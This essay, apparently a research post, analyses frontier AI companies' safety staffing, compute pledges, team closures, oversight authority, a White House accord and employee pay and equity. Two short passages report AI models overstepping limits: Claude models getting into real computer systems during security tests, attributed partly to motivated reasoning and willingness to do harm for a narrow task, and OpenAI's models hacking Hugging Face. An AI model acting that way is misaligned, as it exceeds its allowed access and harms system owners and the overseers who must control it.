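Open posts are easier to count than staff because the companies publish them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the leading companies' careers pages in early March for the research group Epoch AI. Research of every kind made up 12% of open posts at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of open posts at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of that growth was in technical jobs helping customers put AI to use, which rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

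Denain and Hutcheson report no separate figure for safety. Their research shares give a rough upper limit for safety research, provided they classified all of it as research. They report that OpenAI's 21 posts for designing its own chips made up 3% of its list, which puts the whole list at around 700 posts. About 50 of those were in research, covering both capabilities and safety.

The number of open posts doesn't show how many people a company already employs. Twenty open posts might belong to a large team that is growing or to one that doesn't exist yet. One listing may also lead to ten hires, one or none. Anthropic's permanently open advertisement for research engineers, for instance, counts as a single post however many people the company hires through it.

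Safety's share of open posts can also fall because a company adds posts in other areas. Suppose a company lists 100 open posts, with 17 in sales and 10 in safety, and then adds 20 more in sales. Sales' share rises from 17% to 31%, the same rise that Denain and Hutcheson found at Anthropic. Safety's share falls from 10% to 8.3%, even though the company still has ten safety posts open.

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, written in early 2025, reports fewer safety-relevant posts at OpenAI over the preceding year and more at Google DeepMind, without giving numbers for either. Across all employers, the board listed an average of 105 AI-related posts a month in 2024, up from 63 in 2023. The organisation chooses which posts to list and admits that some of its choices are surely mistaken. It also says it got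 better at finding jobs during the period, which may account for some of the 67% increase. That improvement is less likely to explain the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unless staff got better at finding jobs at one of them in particular.

It may now be feasible to track the safety share of job postings over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, updated on 25 November 2026, and a database with staff numbers for many AI companies. Calculating the safety share from the archive would mean classifying every post by its tasks, using the same rules for every date. This now takes little work. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to go through 708 posts at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI over a holiday. Even a perfect classification would cover only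 the jobs the two companies advertised, so it would miss staff who transferred from other teams and researchers recruited privately.

### What happens when safety operations count

Whether to include safety operations, such as abuse monitoring, probably affects a company's safety share more than any other counting choice. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, a website that sorted more than 3,000 job openings at 25 companies in May 2026, counted 58 openings at OpenAI in trust and safety, an industry term for roughly this kind of work. It also counted 195 sales openings, or 29% of OpenAI's total, which implies about 670 openings overall. Trust and safety therefore made up about 8.6% of OpenAI's openings, a larger share than research of all kinds had in March.

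Suppose research was still 7% of the list in May, or 47 posts, and half of those were in safety. Safety research would then be 3.5% of OpenAI's open posts, or 12% with the 58 trust-and-safety posts included. Either figure could be reported as OpenAI's "safety hiring". If the website listed some safety research posts under trust and safety, the true increase from 3.5% would be smaller, because those posts would be in both groups.

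The two analyses of OpenAI's posts found similar shares for sales, 28% in March and 29% in May, but they differ more on hardware. The May website has 60 posts in a category for hardware and chips, while Denain and Hutcheson found 21 for chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven for robotics, a total of 43. OpenAI may have added posts between March and May, or the two analyses may define the categories differently. Safety jobs, such as testing whether a model will help with a bioweapon, are much harder to classify than hardware jobs such as camera engineering.

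Some jobs combine safety research and operations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires its weapons and explosives specialists to stress-test its systems and strengthen its defences before it releases a model. That work is closer to research than to operations, but the same specialist may also spend part of the week judging individual conversations after release.

Including these posts also makes safety headcount a worse guide to spending. Axios reports advertised pay for them in the mid to upper $200,000s a year. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee above $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since advertised pay usually leaves out company shares. Still, a team made up largely of enforcement staff could easily be 10% of a company's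 people and a much smaller share of its payroll.

### A bigger team and a smaller share

If safety staff at the four companies in Olson's count grew by half, from 373 to 560, while total staff doubled from 11,000 to 22,000, safety's share would fall from 3.4% to 2.5%. The companies could accurately announce 187 new safety staff, even as a critic pointed out that safety's share had dropped by a quarter. Only 1.7% of the 11,000 new employees would work on safety, which is a better indicator of the companies' current priorities than the other two figures because it excludes decisions they made years ago.

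The new share is the old share multiplied by the safety team's growth factor and divided by the company's, which in this example is 3.4% × 1.5 ÷ 2. A safety team has to grow as fast as the rest of the company to keep its share.

Frontier companies have grown quickly. Towards the end of 2023, Pasricha's *Pro Weekly* newsletter for The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February. By May 2026 Anthropic had 3,000 employees, ten times as many as in late 2023. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI was planning in March 2026 to expand from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had 200 safety staff in March, it would need about 356 at 8,000 employees to keep the same share.

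There may not be enough trained people for the companies to keep their share of safety staff constant as they grow. Keeping it at 3.4% with 22,000 employees would take about 750 safety staff across the four companies, more than the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese found worldwide. The comparison is loose because Olson's definition was evidently broader. But a company that wants to grow tenfold and keep its share of safety researchers has to train newcomers, move its own engineers into safety work or hire a good part of the existing field. A falling share can therefore mean that managers care less about safety, that they couldn't find enough safety researchers, or that they hired many people for other jobs, such as sales.

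Growth rates across the field are also weak evidence that safety researchers' share is falling. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety growing by 21% a year. One commenter compared this with data on capabilities research, which they guessed was growing by 30–40% a year. At those rates, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would shrink by 7–14% a year. The 21% estimate assumes that every organisation has been its present size since it began, which overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. Another commenter remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

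These shares don't show how many people would be enough. In the discussion under McAleese's post, one participant used figures from ChatGPT and a web search to compare the field with large scientific projects, such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers. The participant took this as a sign that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. But safety researchers can't measure how much work remains, as the genome researchers could by checking how much of the genome was left to sequence. Another participant thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

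### What a standard disclosure would contain

A company that wanted to settle the matter could publish one small table a year. The numbers below are invented.

| | FTEs on 1 January | Hired | Moved in from other teams | Left or moved out | FTEs on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 140 |
| Safety operations | 200 | 150 | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| Whole company | 3,000 | 2,700 | – | 700 | 5,000 |

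Readers could then calculate whichever share they prefer. Safety research falls from 3.3% of staff to 2.8%, and safety research and operations together fall from 10% to 8.8%, although both groups have grown by at least 40%. Because all the figures are for the same two dates, readers don't have to divide a current team's size by an old staff total.

To count its safety staff, a company would have to classify people by what they do, because team names change. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team and, according to Intelligibberish, reassigned its members elsewhere in the company. A count by team name would have dropped by seven even if all of them had carried on with the same work.

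Safety headcounts also need a rule for jobs that are only partly about safety. Someone who spends 40% of the week on safety research should count as 0.4 FTE, and the company should say how it arrived at the 40%. Work that could be classed as either safety or general training, such as work on reward models, could go on a separate line. Otherwise a company could double its safety figure by counting most of its training staff as safety staff, and a rival with identical staff and a stricter definition would look negligent. An outside auditor could check a sample of job descriptions against the categories.

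To show displacement, the table would also need the previous job of each new safety researcher. Suppose that 35 of the 50 in the example had already been doing safety work at other companies, universities, nonprofits or government institutes, and that the other 15 were new to safety, as were the 20 who moved in from other teams. The company would then have brought 35 people into safety research, although 70 joined its team. If some of the 30 who left went into capabilities work, the gain would be smaller. Publishing previous employers could identify individuals in a small team, but totals for each type of employer would be enough.

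Headcounts will also become a worse measure of how much work gets done as AI systems do more of it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Two safety teams of 140 would look the same in this table even if one had plenty of computing power for such agents and the other had hardly any.

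## Compute, authority and stability of safety teams

Besides staff, a safety team needs research compute, which is the computing power it can use for experiments. It also needs to study models before release, have some say over whether they are released, and stay together long enough to finish its projects. A company can withhold any of these without cutting jobs, and news that a team has opened or closed isn't enough to tell whether any resources moved.

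A shortage of compute does the most damage to the largest experiments. Suppose a team wants to test one safety technique on models of four sizes, each needing ten times as much compute as the one before. If the smallest run uses 1 unit, the four runs use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units, or 1,111 in all. With a tenth of that compute, the team can still complete the three smaller runs and may well get a paper out of them, but it can't test the largest model, the only one near the size of what the company is about to release.

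Early access lets a safety team find flaws while the people training the model can still fix them, such as two months before launch. If the team finds a flaw a week after launch, the company can filter the model's answers or withdraw a product that customers already use, but its sales staff will dislike both options.

Safety groups vary in how much authority they have, and may run tests, advise the executive who decides, or hold a veto. Outsiders have difficulty telling these roles apart because a company that always follows its safety advisers looks much like one whose advisers never object.

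### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that RLHF would not be enough for such systems, because people could not reliably supervise them. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

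Few of the staff were new to the company. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the old alignment team had joined, and others came from elsewhere in OpenAI. The new part was the compute OpenAI promised, 20% of what it had "secured to date", spread over the next four years. Leike said this was "not a small amount".

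The promise also served to recruit researchers. In the same announcement, the company told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch, and invited them to apply. Competition for researchers gives companies a reason to make such promises publicly, but less reason to keep them after the researchers have been hired.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date" in July 2023, though people often describe the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power. The pledged amount was fixed, while the company's needs were bound to grow. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have to provide 20 units over four years. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 1,500 units over the same period. It could therefore keep its promise by devoting about 1.3% of its computing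 power to the problem.

OpenAI also promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the Superalignment team specifically. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so compute that other teams used on the problem could also count toward the promise.

### What the Superalignment team received

Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and the team's allocation stayed far below the pledge. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief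 technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, such as a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas.

According to the same source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

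Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation puts the share of compute the team received at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The team lasted a little over ten months, so at an even 5% a year it should have received more than 4% of the original stock by the time it closed. If the New Yorker measured against that stock, the team got less than half of what it was due. If the pledge allowed most of the compute to come late in the four years, which end in July 2027, OpenAI was still on schedule. That would fit the wording of the pledge, but such a schedule makes little sense for a team that had to finish its research within the same four years.

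Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, shares or both, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI has apparently never published a figure that contradicts him.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts may be true, but the first is more worrying for other safety teams, because a team whose compute depends on one executive's standing can lose it in a dispute that has little to do with the team's research.

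Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's. He wrote that safety had lost out to products, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, and that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Reasonable people hold that view, which would justify a small budget for Superalignment but doesn't explain why OpenAI had announced a large one ten months earlier.

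### The other teams that OpenAI closed or split up

In April 2025, the AI newsletter Obsolete described most of the later changes. The last row of the table comes from Intelligibberish's account of OpenAI's staffing.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What happened to its people |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed it in May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; OpenAI reassigned about 25 others |
| Preparedness | Replaced its head in July 2024; he had no direct successor after the next head stepped down in 2025 | Both former heads took other work at OpenAI; several teams share the tasks |
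| AGI Readiness | Closed it in October 2024 | Miles Brundage, the senior adviser in charge, resigned; other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Closed it in February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned its seven members |

Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years, warning that neither it nor any other frontier company was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

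OpenAI's Preparedness program tracks whether models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the program's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and the following spring he disclosed on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards now did the Preparedness work, and that a staff committee had taken over its governance.

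OpenAI had said much the same about Superalignment, whose researchers it moved into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the idea but thought that critics had good reason for scepticism. The arrangement has some merit, because a researcher who sits with the people training a model sees it earlier and can change the training instead of writing a report about the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, partly supported OpenAI's account. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

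Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their exits. Goldman names ten people, including Sutskever and Leike, who resigned that year. They would account for most of the drop. However, the estimate comes from one former employee, who had left in April. It also leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime, so the number of people doing this work may have fallen by less than this.

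Spreading safety work across teams also makes its compute harder to track. The leaders of a separate team can compare its budget with what the company promised, as Superalignment's did. When many teams share the work, outsiders can't tell whether safety experiments use 1% of the chips or 10%, and insiders may not know either. A former employee wrote to Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Researchers in a product team also face that team's launch deadlines. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which counts against placing safety researchers in product teams.

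OpenAI's reply is therefore most believable for Mission Alignment, where the known change is that seven people moved to other teams, and least believable for Superalignment, which lost its leaders and much of its expertise and never received the compute it was promised.

### Who can hold back a model at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the staff-level Safety Advisory Group decides which safeguards a model needs. Its leaders serve one-year terms, which a company spokesperson defended as balancing continuity with fresh perspectives. One year is short for a research programme, though perhaps long enough for a committee that rules on individual models. OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions.

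Altman initially sat on OpenAI's board committee. By September 2024 he had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair, which should have made the committee more independent of management. The committee also lost expertise. Of the five original members who were OpenAI staff, only two still had the same or similar jobs there by April 2025.

Such a committee has power only over the models that the company's rules cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Whoever makes that classification can put a model outside the committee's authority before the safety staff have tested it. OpenAI also released a research tool that it did describe as a frontier model weeks before publishing the tool's safety report.

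In the same month, according to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson suggested that this description was unfair and said that OpenAI's practices remained rigorous. If the report was right, early access had lost much of its value, because a team with only a few days can check for known dangers but will struggle to find new ones.

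OpenAI has since paused training after an accident. Its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in August 2026 the company gave details of a two-week training pause and additional security controls (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted companies to use the extra time to build preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". A pause gives a safety team more time, but the team gets more staff or chips only if managers reassign them.

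### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. "Efforts" could mean staff time, money or chips, and "a substantial fraction" could as easily mean 10% as 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so each percentage point of that compute is worth about $8 billion.

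Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret because safety work spills over into other work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment researchers study the risks of models and test how they behave, but they also train Claude to be helpful and work on its persona.

Final authority at Anthropic lies with the founders. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a group with no financial interest in Anthropic that can dismiss board members for neglecting its mission, but added that it was unclear how this would play out. Mowshowitz, a blogger, read Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. He found that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders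 have left. For now, a safety researcher who wants to stop a launch ultimately has to convince the founders. They may well be easier to convince than most executives, but OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a founder on its side until he fell out with the chief executive.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, after someone misconfigured an outside testing environment. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company gave outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access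 to the company* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

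Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects. They came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Anthropic had said in July that it had hundreds of safety staff, so another hundred would enlarge that group by between a tenth and a half. The transferred employees had been doing capabilities work at Anthropic, so no nonprofit or university lost anyone.

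The value of the transfer depends on how long it lasts. A hundred people do about as much work in six weeks as twelve people do in a year. If the hundred stay through 2027, they will do eight times as much. The transfer also disrupted other work less than a transfer of this size normally would, because pretraining is on hold and its engineers have less to do. Their old managers will presumably want them back in January.

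It is harder to say whether any compute moved. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted Amodei's paragraph about the delay on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and may be using the chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that the company was making several sacrifices at once, including transferring researchers. A third expected an employee to expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators might notice one too, since Amodei wants them to have much the same access as employees. They could help settle the question by publishing how much compute the alignment projects used in October and in December.

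The 14-day wait presumably lets safety staff study a new model before capabilities researchers use it in their work. If a model remains Anthropic's best for 140 days, the wait takes up a tenth of that time. Two weeks is much shorter than the months of testing that OpenAI reportedly once allowed, although Anthropic can begin its tests before the wait starts and continue them afterwards.

The delay fits poorly with the theory that companies neglect safety when a rival is close. Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, yet Anthropic moved staff towards safety. This is only one episode, and the pressure may have been weaker than usual because OpenAI had paused its own training that summer. The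 S-1 fits the theory better. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless its models helped build their own successors.

Amodei believes that competition for staff can push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". This is the reputation effect of the payroll model, as an employer sees it. The evidence is a chief executive's anecdote about his own company. Even if it is accurate, rivals have most reason to copy practices that recruits can see before they join, such as a training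 delay or a 20% pledge, and less reason to copy those they can't see, such as the quarterly chip budget.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the White House deadline

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have published their safety budgets or the share of compute they give to safety work. Google DeepMind has the largest safety team of the three by McAleese's count, but its parent company wants models in products, and in the spring of 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market without a safety report. According to a Fortune article cited by Obsolete, this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If anyone at Google DeepMind wanted the report published before the model was released, they lacked the authority to require it.

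Goldman reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist in 2024, was one of several prominent researchers who considered the threat of AI to humanity overhyped. A company whose chief scientist holds this view has little reason to reserve chips for research on superintelligence.

xAI reportedly had only two or three safety staff in early 2026, so a single resignation could end a whole project. Its parent company, SpaceX, is now responsible for its safety commitments.

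All three companies have since agreed to a staffing requirement by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord leaves the companies to regulate themselves through internal controls and independent audits.

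The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

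The commitments are voluntary, and no deadline obliges the auditors to finish their work.

As Stan lists it, the staffing commitment sets a date but no minimum team size, compute budget or power to stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have people who test and monitor models, so each could comply by renaming an existing group. xAI would have to do more, since a team of six would at least double the safety staff reported in March. Monitoring is also closer to safety operations than to research, so a company could meet the deadline without funding any new experiments.

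The board review may matter more than the new teams. Superalignment had to appeal to the same executives who were refusing its requests for chips. A safety team that can speak directly to independent directors has someone else to appeal to, provided the directors ask how much compute the team has and whether anyone has overruled it.

The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, which left four weeks to form the teams. That is too little time to train a safety researcher, so a company that needs new people by 31 December has to transfer its own engineers, as Anthropic did, or recruit people who already do this work elsewhere. The auditors need staff with similar skills in the same month. If a company fills its team from a nonprofit that tests models, it meets the deadline but leaves fewer independent testers to check on it.

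## Pay, shares and contract terms

Frontier companies usually have to hire experienced safety researchers away from another employer. They can offer a salary, shares that may end up worth far more than the salary, and a bonus for joining or staying. They can also write contracts that make leaving expensive or slow.

### Salaries

Since 2023, California has required employers with at least 15 staff to state a salary range in their job advertisements. The law doesn't require them to disclose shares or bonuses, so the range understates what a researcher at a frontier company earns. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. In December 2025, it advertised for a new Head of Preparedness at $555,000 plus shares.

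Governments pay much less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, including allowances. The ordinary pay scale for US federal employees had a maximum of $195,200 that year.

Total pay at the companies can be many times the advertised salary. Some leading researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic's compensation costs averaged $106,920 a month per employee in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is about $1.28 million a year across all jobs.

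| Post or group | Yearly pay | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, leading researchers | Over $10 million for some | 2025 | Total pay |
| Anthropic, all staff | About $1.28 million on average | Third quarter of 2026 | Compensation cost to the company |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | $555,000 | December 2025 | Salary, with shares on top |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–445,000 | July 2026 | Salary only |
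| Anthropic, enforcement analysts | Mid to upper $200,000s | July 2026 | Advertised pay |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000–145,000 (about $88,000–196,000 at $1.35 to the pound) | 2025 | Salary and allowances |
| US federal employees, ordinary scale | At most $195,200 | 2025 | Salary |

OpenAI's pay range for the biological and chemical post starts about 50% above the federal pay ceiling. Some American agencies can pay specialists more under special rules, but they cannot offer shares.

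Nonprofits have the same problem. One with a generous donor could match a company's salaries but not its shares. If a nonprofit pays $445,000, the top of OpenAI's range, and a company pays the same salary plus shares worth $500,000 a year, the nonprofit pays 47% of what the company does. If the company's share price triples, the figure falls to 23%.

### Safety and capabilities pay

It is much harder to establish whether safety researchers earn less than equally skilled capabilities researchers at the same company. OpenAI's range for the biological and chemical post is $150,000 wide. With ranges that wide, a company could pay its safety staff 10% less at every level of experience and still advertise overlapping ranges for the two kinds of work. Stern avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same biologist, but apparently nobody has published a similar survey of AI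 researchers.

Safety researchers' ordinary salaries are probably close to those of other researchers at the same company. Anthropic considers applicants to its general research-engineer advertisement for whichever team suits them, which would be awkward if one team paid much less than another. OpenAI's retention bonuses in 2025 reportedly went to some safety staff too.

The pay gap between capabilities and safety researchers is probably large at the top. The $10 million that some OpenAI researchers could earn is more than 22 times the top of the salary range for the biological and chemical post. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares a star's total pay with an ordinary researcher's salary. Still, the largest packages reported in the press went to people known for building models, and a company with a strong financial interest in faster progress has more reason to pay such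 sums for capabilities work than for safety work.

The pay of Anthropic's enforcement analysts does not help with the comparison, because their skills are different.

### From a grant to cash

Employees usually get shares in one of two forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free if they stay long enough. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed "exercise price", normally what the share was worth on the day of the grant. Options are worth something only if the share price rises.

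The employee earns the grant gradually through vesting, commonly over four years. Someone who leaves early keeps the vested part and forfeits the rest. Vested shares are normally safe, but until 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take them from departing employees who would not promise not to criticise the company.

Suppose a researcher joins a company when its shares are worth $20 and receives 100,000 restricted stock units, a grant of $2 million. A quarter of the units vest each year. The researcher leaves after two years, when the share price has tripled to $60. The 50,000 vested shares are worth $3 million, and the researcher forfeits the other 50,000, which are worth the same amount.

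If the share price had stayed at $20, leaving would have cost the researcher only $1 million. The company originally promised shares worth $500,000 a year, but those shares are now worth $1.5 million a year if the researcher stays. A rival would have to offer $3 million to make up the loss. A nonprofit paying $300,000 a year would take ten years to pay that much in total.

With options at an exercise price of $20, the forfeited half would be worth $2 million, because each $60 share would cost $20 to buy. The researcher would also need $1 million to exercise the vested half, and companies often give departing employees only about three months to do so. All these figures are before tax.

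Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees may own valuable shares but have no easy way to sell them. They need a private buyer and usually the company's permission. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings to investors this way, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A researcher who sells gives up any later rise in the price of those shares, but depends less on the company's fortunes and can better afford to quit.

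A listing makes the shares easy to sell, but existing holders usually agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, so that heavy selling doesn't depress the price. Anthropic, which listed on 19 November 2026, chose a staggered lock-up. Two days before the listing, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned for existing shareholders to contribute less than 3% of the shares in the offering, so the offering itself gave staff little chance to cash out. But the staggered lock-up let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

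Four more releases, which also cover other kinds of shareholders, add about 1.3 billion shares between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, and the rest come in stages over the following year.

Employees who wait to sell their shares risk a fall in the price. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. An employee who sold 10,000 shares at the opening price would have received $1,115,000, compared with $883,000 at the next day's close. Employees of the chipmaker Cerebras who held on to their shares did badly because the price fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

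Vesting ties a researcher to the job in a way that a lock-up does not. Someone who leaves Anthropic keeps vested shares and waits for permission to sell, just as those who stay do. Once the lock-up ends, people with large vested holdings can leave more easily, since they can live on the proceeds. Recent recruits who leave still lose most of their shares, which have yet to vest.

### What Anthropic's filings show

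Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The "hundreds" of safety staff the company mentioned in July would be 4% to 19% of that total.

Anthropic's compensation bill for the third quarter was $1.7 billion. Dividing it by 5,300 people and three months gives Kabir's average of $106,920 per person per month. But Anthropic was growing quickly, so it probably had fewer employees for most of the quarter and paid more per person than this average suggests. If it had 4,800 employees on average, the figure would be about $118,000 a month.

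Salaries can explain only part of this. At an average salary of $300,000, 5,300 people would cost about $400 million a quarter. Most of the other $1.3 billion is presumably the cost of shares. Companies generally record shares given to employees at their value on the grant date, so the accounts do not show how much employees gained when the price later rose.

At the listing price, the shares behind employees' options and restricted stock units had a gross value of $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. EconoTimes points out that this average does not show what any one employee holds, because the prospectus gives only totals. A small group of early employees may well hold most of the shares. Exercising all the options would cost about $5.2 billion, which reduces the total to $227 billion before tax.

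The average exercise price of the options was $2.91, and the shares listed at $83, more than 28 times as high. Someone who received $1 million in shares at $2.91 would have had $28.5 million at the listing, compared with $1 million for a colleague who received the same dollar amount at $83. For people with grants of similar size, the date they joined can therefore affect the value of their shares far more than whether they work on safety or capabilities.

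The restricted stock units give a better idea of what keeps people at Anthropic. On 19 November, employees held about 1.03 billion units that they had not yet worked long enough to earn. If everyone had resigned that day, they would have forfeited $85 billion at the listing price, an average of $16 million each, plus any unvested options.

The company would have lost even more. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the S-1 "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing a slogan that OpenAI's employees posted in November 2023 while demanding Altman's return.

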